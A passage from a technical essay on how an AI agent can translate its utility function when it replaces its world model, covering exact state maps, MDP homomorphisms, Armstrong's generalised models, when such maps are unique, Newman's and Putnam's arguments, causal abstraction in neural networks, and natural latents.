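- A₁ equals A₀φ, so the prediction is A₀φT₁ʸT₁ˣ.
- φT₁ʸ equals T₀ʸφ, so it is also A₀T₀ʸφT₁ˣ.
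- φT₁ˣ equals T₀ˣφ, so it is also A₀T₀ʸT₀ˣφ.

The last expression is the old model's prediction when it starts from the translation of s. A longer sequence repeats the same step, moving φ one place to the right each time. If the map is exact, a new state and its image therefore lead to the same predicted reading after every sequence of actions.

Suppose the agent gave up the old model because of a wrong prediction. After certain actions in some situation, the old model predicted one reading, while the new model correctly predicts another. No exact map can send the new model's state for that situation to the old model's state for it. If the agent could have reached the situation for certain from an earlier state, an exact map also can't send that earlier state to an old state that leads to the wrong prediction. If the agent mispredicted only because it was mistaken about which state it was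 in, it needs to correct that belief but can keep the old model.

Exact maps are therefore mostly limited to changes of model that the agent's observations did not force. For example, an agent might adopt a theory with isotopes because the theory is simpler, even though the agent's instruments cannot tell one isotope from another. When evidence against the old model caused the change, the resemblance that de Blanc expected between the models is usually not close enough for an exact map.

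In the corridor example, a small disagreement between the models is enough to rule out an exact map. De Blanc's output matrices give new cell 1 the reading "left end", and old cell 1 is the only old cell with that reading, so an exact φ must send new cell 1 to old cell 1 with certainty. If the agent then moves right three times, it reaches old cell 4, the right end, in the old model and new cell 4, where the sensor reads "neither", in the new model. The first equation requires φ to send new cell 4 to old cell 4, but the second rules this out because their readings differ. No exact map therefore exists, whether or not φ is stochastic. By taking the same three steps, the agent would also have learned that its corridor was longer than it thought.

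The proof has a gap when φ is stochastic, because it covers only the last reading in a sequence, not the joint distribution of successive readings. Suppose that in an agent's old model a coin has either two heads or two tails, and in its new model the coin is fair, so there is one state instead of two. Let φ map the fair coin to each trick coin with probability one half. Tossing a coin does not change what kind of coin it is, so the first equation holds. Both sides of the second equation give heads a probability of one half on any toss, so it holds too, and φ is exact by the definition. But the old model rules out a head followed by a tail, which the new model allows.

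An exact map preserves the probability of whole sequences of readings if it meets a stricter condition: every old state to which φ gives positive probability must predict the same readings as the new state does. An exact map always meets this condition if it assigns one old state to each new state, or if each new state has a single certain reading, as in the corridor.

### Translating the actions as well

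The argument also assumes that an action has the same name in both models. Ravindran and Barto dropped this assumption. Their MDP homomorphisms consist of a state map f and, for each state s, an action map gₛ that sends each action available in s to one available in f(s). Taking action a in s must have the same expected reward as taking gₛ(a) in f(s). For each state t in the image, the first action must also be as likely to lead to a state that f maps to t as the second is to lead to t itself.

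His first example is a grid with a goal in one corner, symmetrical about the diagonal. Moving east from a square on one side of the diagonal has the same effect as moving north from its mirror image, so a single state can represent both squares if "east" in one translates to "north" in the other. In another example, action a1 leads from state s2 to s4 with probability 0.8 and to s1 with probability 0.2. From s3, a1 leads to s4 with probability 0.2 and to s1 with probability 0.8. Action a2 has the opposite probabilities to a1 in both states. A map can merge s2 and s3 if it swaps the names of the two actions in s3, but not if it keeps them the same.

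Mapping actions as well as states can sometimes make an exact translation possible after a failed prediction. Suppose an agent in the four-cell corridor pushes "right", finds itself at the left end, and concludes that its controls are reversed. Its new model has the same four cells, with the effects of the two actions exchanged. No exact map exists if actions keep their names. The sensor requires the new left end to correspond to the old one, but pushing "right" there moves the agent in the old model and has no effect in the new one. If gₛ exchanges the two actions in every cell, mapping each cell to itself is exact. The old model's error was about the agent's motors, and the utility function depends only on the corridor, which the old model described correctly.

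The agent can reuse its plans as well as its utilities. Ravindran proved that an optimal policy for the image gives an optimal policy for the original. The agent looks up the translated state, finds the action the policy assigns to it, and takes an action that translates to that one. If several actions do, his construction gives them equal probability.

Action maps do not help with the longer corridor. The sensor again fixes where the two ends map. New cell 2 must map to old cell 2, the only interior cell next to the left end, and new cell 4 must likewise map to old cell 3. New cell 3 is one step from new cell 2, so it must map to an interior cell one step from old cell 2, which can only be old cell 3. But it is also one step from new cell 4, so by the same reasoning it must map to old cell 2. No old cell meets both requirements, however the actions are renamed. Keeping the actions fixed,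 as de Blanc did, also gives the designers less to get right.

### Maps that cover part of the new model

When no exact map covers the whole new model, one may still cover part of it. Physicists use many old theories this way. The ideal gas law says that one mole of any gas at temperature T and volume V has pressure RT/V, where R is a constant. The van der Waals law makes two corrections. It subtracts from the volume an amount b, for the space the molecules take up, and subtracts from the pressure a term a/V², for the attraction between them:

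P = RT/(V − b) − a/V².

Suppose the old model describes a gas by its volume and temperature and uses the ideal gas law. The new model also records which gas it is and uses the van der Waals law, whose constants a and b differ from gas to gas. The natural φ drops the name of the gas and keeps the volume and temperature. The table gives the predicted readings, for one mole at 300 kelvin, of a pressure gauge that rounds to the nearest tenth of a bar.

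| Volume | Ideal gas (old model) | Carbon dioxide (new model) | Helium (new model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 litres | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 litres | 49.9 | 40.0 | 52.2 |

φ preserves the reading for both gases at 25 litres but for neither at 0.5 litres, where the two errors are in opposite directions. One could therefore use φ as a partial function that assigns old states only to dilute gases.

Agreement in the dilute states is not enough for an exact map if the agent has a piston, because the agent can compress the gas until the models' predictions diverge. By the earlier proof, an exact map cannot cover even the state at 25 litres unless the agent cannot leave the region where the models agree. Bakirtzis and colleagues describe a construction that would keep it there. They "puncture" an MDP by removing a set of unwanted states and every action that has any chance of leading into them,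 and they use this to keep a robot away from obstacles. Here the unwanted states would be those the map does not cover. The agent would lose some strokes of the piston, but its utilities could be translated exactly.

In the corridor, forbidding one move is enough to make an exact map possible on part of the new model. If we keep new cells 1 to 3 and forbid the step right from new cell 3, we can match them exactly with old cells 1 to 3, but this region leaves out the right end, where the agent wants to be. If we instead keep new cells 3 to 5 and forbid the step left from new cell 3, we can match them exactly with old cells 2 to 4, and this region includes the goal. The two maps disagree about new cell 3, which matches old cell 3 when the agent measures from the left wall and old cell 2 when it measures from the right. De Blanc's program divided new cell 3 between these same two old cells.

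Ravindran uses partial homomorphisms for a more practical purpose. The rooms of a building may be alike while each wing is unique, so a robot can use one model for all the rooms and treat everything outside the current room as a single state that it never leaves. He also points out that such equivalences depend on the task. A shoe may be the best available hammer for driving a nail, although shoes and hammers are not equivalent in general. Lumping the rest of the building together does no harm for a robot learning to cross a room, but an agent translating its values would still need a utility for that outside state, which the map does not supply.

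### Relations instead of functions

A more radical step is to stop requiring the map to be a function. In *“Generalised” models*, a set of slides from his time at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong proposed a format meant to cover nearly any kind of model, from Aristotle's physics to quantum mechanics. A generalised model has a set of features, such as temperature, each with its possible values. It also has a set of environments, or worlds, which are the combinations of values that the model covers, and a probability distribution Q over them.

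Q contains the model's laws. *Generalised models*, a later post in the same series, gives a toy gas law in which pressure and volume are whole numbers from 1 to 4 and temperature is their product. Each of the 16 permitted combinations has probability 1/16. A temperature of 7 has probability zero, because no two of these numbers multiply to 7.

A relation r links worlds of the old model to worlds of the new one, and a world may have any number of links. For a set B of old worlds, r(B) is the set of all new worlds linked to any of them, and r⁻¹ does the same in the other direction. Armstrong counts r as a morphism, his term for a structure-preserving correspondence, if it satisfies two inequalities:

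Q₀(B) ≤ Q₁(r(B)) for every set B of old worlds, and Q₁(C) ≤ Q₀(r⁻¹(C)) for every set C of new worlds.

One can picture probability flowing along the links from old worlds to new ones. All of B's probability flows into the new worlds linked to B, so they must hold at least as much probability as B. They may hold more, because probability can also flow into them from old worlds outside B.

Suppose the old model gives a lump of material probability 0.5 of being diamond, 0.3 of being graphite and 0.2 of containing no carbon. The new model has three kinds of structure, α, β and γ, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Diamond and graphite are each linked to both α and β, and "no carbon" is linked to γ. For diamond alone, the first inequality is 0.5 ≤ 0.8, where 0.8 is the combined probability of α and β. This inequality holds, and so do all the others.

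Some sets satisfy more than an inequality. Armstrong calls a set of old worlds r-stable if following the links to the new model and back returns exactly the same set. Diamond alone is not r-stable, because the links lead to α and β and then back to graphite as well. Diamond and graphite together are. For an r-stable set B, the two inequalities give

Q₀(B) ≤ Q₁(r(B)) ≤ Q₀(r⁻¹(r(B))) = Q₀(B),

so all the terms are equal. Here both sides are 0.8. A relation thus preserves the probability of "carbon of some kind" exactly, while it only sets limits for diamond. If the utility function depended only on whether the lump contained carbon, the relation would be enough to translate it.

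When r links each new world to only one old world, this condition requires the probabilities of the new worlds linked to each old world to add up to that old world's probability. This resembles lumpability, except that the probabilities are of worlds rather than of moves between states. They depend on the agent's initial beliefs as well as on the model's laws.

### Allowing for an old model that was wrong

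Armstrong's inequalities fail when two models disagree about the probability of an r-stable set, so they don't avoid the problem of misprediction. In *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism*, Armstrong (2021) acknowledges that no morphism satisfying them exists between the ideal gas law and a model of bouncing atoms, because the gas law is only an approximation. The same is true of Newtonian mechanics and relativity. He offers two ways around this problem.

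One approach is to divide a change of model into two stages, which his slides call a refinement and an improvement and use to describe most changes. In the refinement, a partial function maps the new worlds onto all the old ones, and the probabilities still match those of the old model. In the improvement, the worlds stay the same and the probabilities become more accurate. The map has to be exact only for the refinement, so the old model's errors no longer prevent an exact map from existing.

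Unfortunately, almost any map then qualifies. Any partial function that reaches every old world satisfies the inequalities if we divide each old world's probability among the new worlds that map to it. A function that sent the new model's diamonds to "no carbon" and its lumps of lead to "diamond" would qualify as easily as a sensible one, so the loosened condition can't tell us which map to choose.

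The other way is to accept weaker relations and measure how far they are from satisfying the original inequalities. *Generalised models* lists several such relations. The most useful requires only that every world with positive probability, in either model, is linked to at least one such world in the other. For any relation r, L(r) is the smallest total change to the two probability distributions that would make the inequalities hold, so it is zero exactly when r already satisfies them. Suppose the new model gave α, β and γ the probabilities 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3. Carbon then has probability 0.8 in the old model and 0.7 in the new, and "no carbon" has 0.2 and 0.3. The smallest correction is 0.1 for each, so L(r) = 0.2.

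Armstrong suggests L(r) as a measure of how severe an ontological crisis is in practice. It is small if the models make similar predictions, or if they differ only in situations to which both assign low probability. He notes that it ignores how different the models' concepts are. L(r) has a further problem for an agent that acts on its translated utilities, because the loss from an inexact map depends on which situations the agent ends up in. Situations that were improbable when the agent calculated L(r) may become common if it finds that they have high translated utility.

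### Which correspondences should count?

Armstrong introduced the formalism in *Generalised models as a category*. He wrote there that he was not fully sold on category theory, the general mathematics of structures and the maps between them, but valued the careful thinking it required. In his slides, he lists the features and the improvements to Q as poorly integrated, and adds that this makes changes of model not so easy to understand.

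In May 2022 a category theorist published a longer critique, concluding mainly that nobody had yet identified the right class of morphisms, and that until someone did, there would be little to apply category theory to. The critic was sure that none of the proposed classes captured the changes of model that matter. An ordinary Bayesian update is the clearest example of a change they miss. If the agent learns that the lump contains carbon, it discards the world "no carbon", which had positive probability in the old model and now has no counterpart in the new one. *Generalised models* concedes that this relation meets none of the consistency conditions, although its inverse is well behaved. The failure does little harm when translating utilities, because φ maps new worlds to old ones and every remaining world still has an old counterpart, but it matters more for a theory meant to describe how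 models change.

A second criticism was that a relation specifies only which worlds are compatible, while the models assign probabilities. Armstrong had proved that any relation satisfying his inequalities comes from a joint model, which is a probability distribution over linked pairs of worlds with marginals Q₀ and Q₁. He also showed that a relation can have more than one joint model. In the lump example, every joint model assigns probability 0.2 to the pair of "no carbon" and γ, but the remaining 0.8 can be distributed in different ways. The table shows two of them.

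| Pair of worlds | First joint model | Second joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond and α | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Diamond and β | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Graphite and α | 0 | 0.3 |
| Graphite and β | 0.3 | 0 |

In both columns, the probabilities total 0.5 for diamond, 0.3 for graphite, and 0.4 each for α and β. A joint model determines a stochastic state map, because we can use it to calculate the probability of each old world given a new one. With utilities of 10 for diamond and 4 for graphite, as before, the first joint model makes α worth 10 and β worth 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5. The second makes α worth 5.5 and β worth 10. An agent that could turn one into the other would turn β into α under the first joint model and α into β under the second, although the two models and the relation between them are the same in both cases.

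The critic suggested using the joint distribution as the morphism instead of a relation, provided that its totals, or marginals, reproduce the two original models. The critic also warned that marginals may not exist when a model assigns probabilities to only some sets of worlds. The joint distribution is better than a relation for translating utilities because it makes explicit the information needed for φ, which a relation lacks.

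It does not say where that information should come from. Any two probability distributions have at least one joint distribution with the right marginals, namely the one in which the two variables are independent. In the example, independence would give every new world the same translation: diamond with probability 0.5, graphite with 0.3 and no carbon with 0.2. Then α, β and γ would all be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.2, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one to another. Excluding such a joint distribution requires further constraints, such as requiring φ to commute with the agent's actions, or evidence about what the old words referred to.

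## When is the map unique?

An exact map may exist and still leave the agent's goal undecided, because several exact maps can give the same new state different utilities. One cause is symmetry in the old model. An automorphism α relabels the old states but leaves every transition probability and every predicted reading unchanged. In matrices, αT₀ = T₀α for every action, and A₀α = A₀. If φ is exact, then so is α∘φ, which translates a new state with φ and then relabels the result:

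αφT₁ = αT₀φ = T₀αφ, and A₀αφ = A₀φ = A₁.

Ties between inexact maps arise in the same way. Replacing φ with α∘φ and φ⁻¹ with φ⁻¹∘α⁻¹ leaves the total in de Blanc's measure unchanged, because the relabellings cancel out.

The new state s has utility U(φ(s)) under the first map and U(α(φ(s))) under the second. These are equal if U is invariant under α, meaning that each old state has the same utility as its relabelled counterpart. Otherwise the two maps can give s different utilities. For example, exchanging the labels of two carbon atoms is a symmetry of atomic physics, and it leaves the diamond maximizer's utility unchanged because the amount of diamond stays the same. The same exchange can change the utility if the goal is to protect one particular carbon atom.

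### Four rooms in a ring

Suppose an agent's old model has four identical rooms in a ring, numbered clockwise. The agent can step clockwise or anticlockwise, and its sensor gives the same reading everywhere. The programmers gave room 1 a utility of 1 and the other rooms 0. The agent then adopts a new model that also has four identical rooms in a ring, labelled a, b, c and d clockwise. An exact map that sends each new room to a single old room must preserve the clockwise order, so where it sends room a determines where it sends the others.

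| Map | Room a | Room b | Room c | Room d | New room with utility 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | a |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | d |
| Third | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | c |
| Fourth | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | b |

All four maps are isomorphisms and score a perfect zero on de Blanc's measure, but each sends the agent to a different room. His corridor didn't have this problem because its mirror image swaps left and right, which he ruled out by keeping the actions and readings fixed. If a map could also swap the ring's two actions, as Ravindran and Barto allowed, four reflections would qualify too, and eight maps would tie.

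Averaging the four maps gives a map that sends every new room to each old room with probability 1/4. Every new room then has utility 1/4, so the agent has no reason to go anywhere. The averaged map is still exact, because the two conditions are linear in φ and any average of exact maps therefore satisfies them. Linear programming could return this map if it uses an interior-point method, since these tend to stop in the middle of the set of solutions, where the averaged map is. The simplex method stops at a corner of the set, which here is one of the four isomorphisms.

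The return map φ⁻¹ rules this out. The averaged map discards all information about which room the agent is in, so no return map can recover it. At best, the round trip gives each room a probability of 1/4 after every step, while the true model gives one room a probability of 1. Each column then adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to the total. With four rooms, two actions and two directions of simulation, there are 16 such columns, for a total of about 22.2. De Blanc's measure therefore clearly rules out the averaged map, but it does not distinguish among the four maps that score zero.

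No rule based on structure alone could choose one isomorphism over the others. Suppose a rule picks the first map. If we rotate the numbers of the old rooms by one place, all the input matrices stay the same, so the rule must return the same matrix as before. But the numbering is supposed to be irrelevant, so the rule must also return that matrix with its rows rotated to match the new numbers. Only the averaged map satisfies both conditions, and it is not an isomorphism. De Blanc's first two requirements, that only structure should matter and that isomorphic models should get an isomorphism, therefore conflict whenever the old model has a symmetry and the rule has to return a single map. His program avoids the conflict by starting from random values, so two copies of the same agent could run it and end up with different goals.

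The agent's beliefs about where it is, which de Blanc's models don't include, can sometimes single out one map. Suppose the agent was certain that it was in room 1, and is now certain that it is in room c. If we require φ to translate its present belief into its former one, only the third map qualifies. This assumes that the former belief was right. If the agent instead thought all four rooms equally likely, its beliefs don't single out a map, but the choice of map also matters little, because stepping around the ring would have left the four probabilities equal and its expected utility was 1/4 whatever it did.

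Several exact maps can exist even without symmetry. Suppose a sealed bottle of milk is fresh, then stale one step later, then spoiled for good, while the agent's sensor shows only the bottle. The three states have no symmetry, because each has a different place in the sequence. If the new model has the same three states under other names, one exact map matches them in order. Another sends the new fresh state to "stale" and the other two to "spoiled", and a third sends all three to "spoiled". All three maps commute with the passage of time and preserve the sensor readings. Here the return map does pick out one of them, because only the first map loses no information.

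### What the agent's observations can settle

A simple condition on the old model guarantees that there is at most one exact map: no two different distributions over its states predict the same reading after every sequence of actions. (The empty sequence counts, so the present reading is included.)

The proof uses the earlier result that an exact map preserves predictions. Let w be any sequence of actions, and write T₀ʷ and T₁ʷ for the products of the corresponding transition matrices. If φ and ψ are both exact, then for every new state s,

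A₀T₀ʷφ(s) = A₁T₁ʷ(s) = A₀T₀ʷψ(s).

So φ(s) and ψ(s) are distributions over old states that predict the same reading after every sequence. By the condition, they are the same distribution. This is true of every new state s, so φ and ψ are the same map.

Programmers can check the condition before the agent has any new model, because it concerns only the old one. For a model with n states, they need to check only sequences of up to n − 1 actions, since longer ones add nothing new. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) gives the test for a single reading. Any two mixtures of hidden states that have no state in common predict different readings exactly when the columns of the output matrix are linearly independent. The columns cannot be independent if there are more states than readings, but one can then look at several steps in a row, as *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement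 Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (2022) points out.

The four-cell corridor has only three readings, and its two interior cells look alike. One extra step is enough to separate them.

| Reading | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | left end | neither | neither | right end |
| After a step right | neither | neither | right end | right end |

For any distribution over the cells, the chance of reading "left end" now is the probability of cell 1, and the chance of reading "right end" now is that of cell 4. The chance of reading "right end" after a step right is the probability of cells 3 and 4 together, so subtracting the probability of cell 4 gives that of cell 3, and cell 2 has the remaining probability. Two distributions with the same predictions must therefore be equal. The corridor meets the condition, so any model with an exact map to it has only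 one such map.

The condition has to cover distributions as well as single states, because φ may be stochastic. Suppose we add a fair coin to the old model that allowed only a two-headed or a two-tailed coin. Each coin gives heads a different probability, so no two states predict the same readings. But an even mixture of the two trick coins matches the fair coin on any single toss. A fair coin in the new model therefore has two exact translations, "fair" and "half two-headed, half two-tailed". If the goal is to own fair coins, its utility is 1 under the first translation and 0 under the second. Being able to tell any two states apart is a much weaker requirement than linearly independent columns, and *Sample-Efficient Learning of POMDPs with Multiple Observations In Hindsight* (2023) draws the same distinction for partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the agent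 sees readings but not states.

As before, the mixture of trick coins fails as a translation if φ must preserve the probabilities of whole sequences of readings. Such a φ is unique if any two distributions over old states give different probabilities to some sequence. If φ must also send each new state to a single old state, this only needs to hold for any two old states.

*Optimistic MLE* (Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2022), an analysis of how agents learn POMDPs, uses a quantitative version of this condition. For action sequences of some fixed length, the distance between the predictions of two distributions must be at least a positive constant c times the distance between the distributions. Then, if two maps each reproduce the new model's predictions to within a distance ε, the old distributions they assign to a new state can be at most 2ε/c apart. With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.5, this bound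 is 0.04, where the greatest possible distance is 2. With c = 0.001, the bound is 20, which excludes nothing, so an old model can meet the condition for uniqueness and still leave the translation almost undetermined in practice.

Some goals are still safe if the old model fails the test. By the same proof, φ(s) and ψ(s) always predict the same readings, so the two maps can translate a goal differently only if the goal gives different utilities to distributions that the agent could never tell apart with its sensors. In the extreme case, the ring, all four rooms predict the same readings, so the only safe goal gives them all the same utility.

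In a finite model, every safe goal is a weighted sum of predicted readings. For instance, the goal of standing in old cell 3 is the chance of reading "right end" after a step right minus the chance of reading it now. Such a goal is closer to a goal about sensory input than de Blanc wanted, though it isn't quite one, because it concerns what the sensor would show after actions the agent may never take.

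Such a formula can be applied to a new model without a map, but it may not be the only one. Standing in old cell 3 can also be expressed as the chance of reading "left end" after two steps left minus the chance of reading it after one. In the five-cell corridor, the first formula picks out new cell 4, next to the right-hand wall, and the second picks out new cell 3, two steps from the left-hand wall. The matrices did not determine which of these two interpretations of the goal to use. If an exact map existed, it would preserve every prediction, so the two formulas would agree.

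### Can structure alone fix what a state refers to?

The ring is an instance of an old problem in philosophy. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we can know only the structure of the unperceived world. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that this would leave us knowing almost nothing. By his definition, two systems have the same structure if one can pair off their members so that related members of one always correspond to related members of the other. He gave the example of four people who each know two of the others, forming a ring. Four dots on a circle, with lines between neighbours, have the same structure.

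Any four objects form a ring under some relation, because any set of pairs is a relation in the logic Russell used. For four numbered teacups, the pairs (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 1) are such a relation. The claim that some relation gives the world a certain structure therefore implies only that the world has enough objects. Newman considered the defence that bare lists of pairs should not count as real relations. He answered that once the objects have names, we can find a real but trivial relation with the same pattern, such as having names from different alphabets. We would then have to separate important relations from trivial ones, and structure gives us no way to do that.

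A later version of the argument concerns theories in which "there is something such that" replaces the terms for unobservable things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, Demopoulos and Friedman showed in 1985 that such a theory is true if it is consistent, its observable consequences are true, and there are enough objects. Two such theories with the same observable consequences would then be equally true, whatever they were meant to be about.

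Newman's objection applies only in part to state maps. He allowed that a statement about structure is informative if it concerns "a given, definite, relation", and the new model's transition matrices supply one for each action. Stepping clockwise leads from room a to room b, and φ has to preserve that relation. We can't define a different relation on the new rooms and call it "clockwise". Given relations can even distinguish states that the sensors cannot. The milk, for example, can go from fresh to stale but never back.

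How much this helps depends on where the matrices came from. Liu and colleagues note that several POMDPs can represent the same decision problem, so experience does not determine a model's hidden states. If an agent learned its new model from experience, the model's hidden states depend on how the agent learned, and another agent with the same experience might have learned different ones. Natural latents, a class of hidden variables proposed for translating between models, are likewise unique only up to isomorphism.

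### A rock that computes

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam went further and argued that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states and rules for moving between them. A physical system implements the machine if the system's states map onto the machine's states in the right way. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the construction using a machine that alternates between states A and B, and a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07. Light and gravity from its surroundings keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in the same physical state twice. If we map all its states during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes to A, and the rest to B, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the machine would.

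This state map has very strange fibres, and Chalmers objected that it covers only what actually happened to the rock. To implement the machine, the rock must also satisfy counterfactuals. It would have to go from A to B however it came to be in A, even if a passing truck had shaken it. If the machine also had states C and D, with a rule that C leads to D, something in the rock would have to correspond to that rule even if the rock never entered C.

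An exact state map already meets this demand, because φT₁ = T₀φ covers every action in every new state, including states the agent never reaches. Putnam's rock would not meet it. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) defends the weaker claim that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton, the sequence of states it passes through on one particular run. A trace is not enough for an agent that has to compare actions, most of which it won't take.

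But Chalmers found his own requirement easier to meet than it looks. If a system has a memory that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, and a dial that stays wherever one sets it, then it implements every automaton with the same relation between inputs and outputs. One picks a starting state for the automaton, works out where each sequence of inputs would take it, and maps the memory state for that sequence to the resulting state. The dial provides extra states to map to any of the automaton's states that remain. With this memory and dial added, a machine that always outputs zero would implement a machine that tests whether numbers are prime and then outputs zero regardless.

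Fixing the inputs and outputs does not prevent the trick, because here the inputs are the agent's actions and the outputs are its readings. In the example of the lamp behind a wall, a new model without the lamp had no exact map to the old one. An exact map exists if we add to the new model a chip that records which of the two switching actions the agent took last, again without affecting its readings. The map sends "last action: on" to "lamp on" and "last action: off" to "lamp off". The agent will then value the chip's record as it once valued the light, although its new model has no lamp.

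Chalmers responded by requiring the automaton to have more structure. Each state of his combinatorial-state automaton is a list of components, and each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. The rules for how each component depends on the others must hold for every combination of values. A memory can still imitate such an automaton, but only if every component records the previous values of all the components. With three components, the system triples in size at each step and is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. He concluded that no physically possible system could do this, but thought the definition still needed a further condition, such as a uniform mechanism behind each rule.

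For state maps, the analogous condition is that φ should translate part by part, as a dictionary from nuclei to atoms does. This constrains φ strongly if the old model has many interacting parts, but an old model with little detail will still fit many things in the world. For example, the condition does not exclude the chip, because the lamp and the chip are each a single part with two states. Chalmers accepted that most systems implement some very simple automata.

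### When any function can serve as the map

The same problem has reappeared in research on neural networks. To show that a network uses a certain algorithm, researchers look for a map from its internal activity to the algorithm's variables. They test the map by replacing the part of the activity that supposedly holds one variable with the corresponding part from a different input, and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. If it always does, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

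Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test becomes trivial if the map can be any invertible function of each layer's activity. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it:

- The possible inputs are countable.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- Every layer can still lead to any output.
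- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption serves the same purpose as Chalmers's input memory. Because a layer's activity still identifies the input, the map can compute the value of the algorithm's variable and store it in a separate coordinate. The third assumption lets the map arrange the rest of the activity so that changing this coordinate has the right effect on the output. The map, rather than the network, therefore performs the computation that the algorithm describes.

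The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. In one, a language model reads a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm first checks the order in which the names appear. With a flexible non-linear map, untrained models with random weights passed the intervention test 100% of the time. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model had been trained. In a simpler task that asks whether two pairs of objects match in the same way, non-linear maps scored over 80% on an untrained network.

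All the maps failed for an algorithm that copies the first object before comparing anything. They scored about 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their non-linear map. A map trained on sentences with one set of names also did badly on sentences with other names. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new cases.

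Fixing the inputs and outputs does not make the map unique, since the theorem already assumes they are fixed. If an agent's new model is a large neural network and φ may be any function of its internal activity, a close match with the old model is therefore weak evidence that φ picks out what the old states referred to. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) similarly conclude that whether a system implements an algorithm depends on which maps are allowed, so an account of implementation has to specify the admissible maps.

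### Ways to break a tie

The usual choice is to admit only simple maps, which in neural networks often means linear ones. Geiger and colleagues describe a trained network for the matching task in which rotating a layer's coordinates was enough to reveal the algorithm. But admitting only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, and Geiger and colleagues also cite small recurrent networks that do not. More generally, a map is simple only relative to a way of describing the new states. In the ring, the four maps are equally simple, but the first looks simplest because of the order in which we happened to name the rooms.

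Simplicity can also favour the wrong map. Suppose the new model contains both the chip and a real lamp, whose bulb fails to light 1% of the time. In the old model, the switch always worked. Mapping the chip to the old lamp is exact and simple. Mapping the real lamp to the old lamp is not exact, because the old model was wrong about the bulb. An agent that prefers exact maps will press the switch and never replace the bulb. Geiger and colleagues similarly point out that, to say a network misrepresents something, one must sometimes prefer an abstraction that fits the network slightly less well to one that reproduces its errors perfectly.

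Matching objects by causal role would distinguish the lamp from the chip if the old model included the lamp's effects, such as warming the air and letting a person read. Some philosophers answer Newman similarly, by counting only natural or causally significant relations. Matching by causal role works only if the programmers described enough causes and effects, got them roughly right, and no other object in the new model plays the same role. It therefore fails for the ring, where all four rooms have identical causes and effects.

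Labelled examples can single out one map when the structure of the models allows several. If someone tells the agent that room c is room 2, only the fourth rotation fits, because the order of the rooms fixes the rest, and room 1 is room b. If reflections are also allowed, room 1 could be either b or d, and the agent would need a second label. A label for room 1 would identify the goal room in both cases. Programmers could do the same by hanging a sign in one room, if both models include the sign and the sensor can read it. The agent could then identify every room by counting its steps to the sign, and the old model would meet the condition for uniqueness.

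Labels work only if somebody can recognise the old state in the new model or point to it in the world, and human feedback can be ambiguous. Using labels also means giving up de Blanc's first requirement, because a label adds information that the two models' structure does not contain. Newman made a similar concession on Russell's behalf, arguing that we can know something substantial about the unperceived world only if we directly understand at least one relation, such as what it is for two events to be next to each other in space and time.

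## Which hidden variables are guaranteed to translate between models?

A utility function rarely depends on everything in a state. The diamond maximizer's depends only on the amount of diamond, and the utility function of de Blanc's temperature regulator depends only on the temperature of a region. An agent with such a goal only needs a function g that computes the old variable from variables in the new model. It can then assign the utility U(g(v)) to a new state in which those variables have the value v. It doesn't need to map whole states, so the models may differ in many other ways.

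Such a variable is often latent, meaning that a model uses it to explain observations but the agent cannot observe it directly. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when one agent, Alice, can guarantee that her latent variable is a function of those of another agent, Bob, whatever latents he turns out to use. Programmers face the same question if they write a utility function before anyone knows which model will replace the old one. If Alice has the old model and Bob the new one, the guaranteed function goes from new to old, as φ does.

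Alice and Bob assign the same joint probability distribution to two observables, X₁ and X₂, which could be two batches of die rolls or two separate parts of a gas. Their latents and their predictions about other things may differ completely.

### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose someone draws a die from a bag of loaded dice and rolls it 1,000 times. The first 500 rolls are evidence about the last 500, because many early sixes suggest a die that favours six. But if we already know the die's bias (the probability of each face), the early rolls are no further evidence about the later ones. A latent, or hidden variable, mediates between two observables if they are independent given its value. Here, the bias mediates between the two batches of rolls. Wentworth and Lorell require both agents' latents to mediate in this way.

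A variable is redundant over X₁ and X₂ if you can work out its value from either one alone. In symbols, it equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. For example, a bicycle's colour is redundant over small patches of a photograph of it, since any one patch shows the colour.

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example. It is redundant because any part of the gas that contains many molecules gives a good estimate of it. It is also a mediator, since once we know the temperature, the detailed motion in one part reveals almost nothing about the motion in a distant part. Both conditions hold only approximately.

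### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

The central theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant variable. Intuitively, if X₁ and X₂ each contain the redundant variable, they share that information. Everything they share must go through the mediator, so the mediator contains it too.

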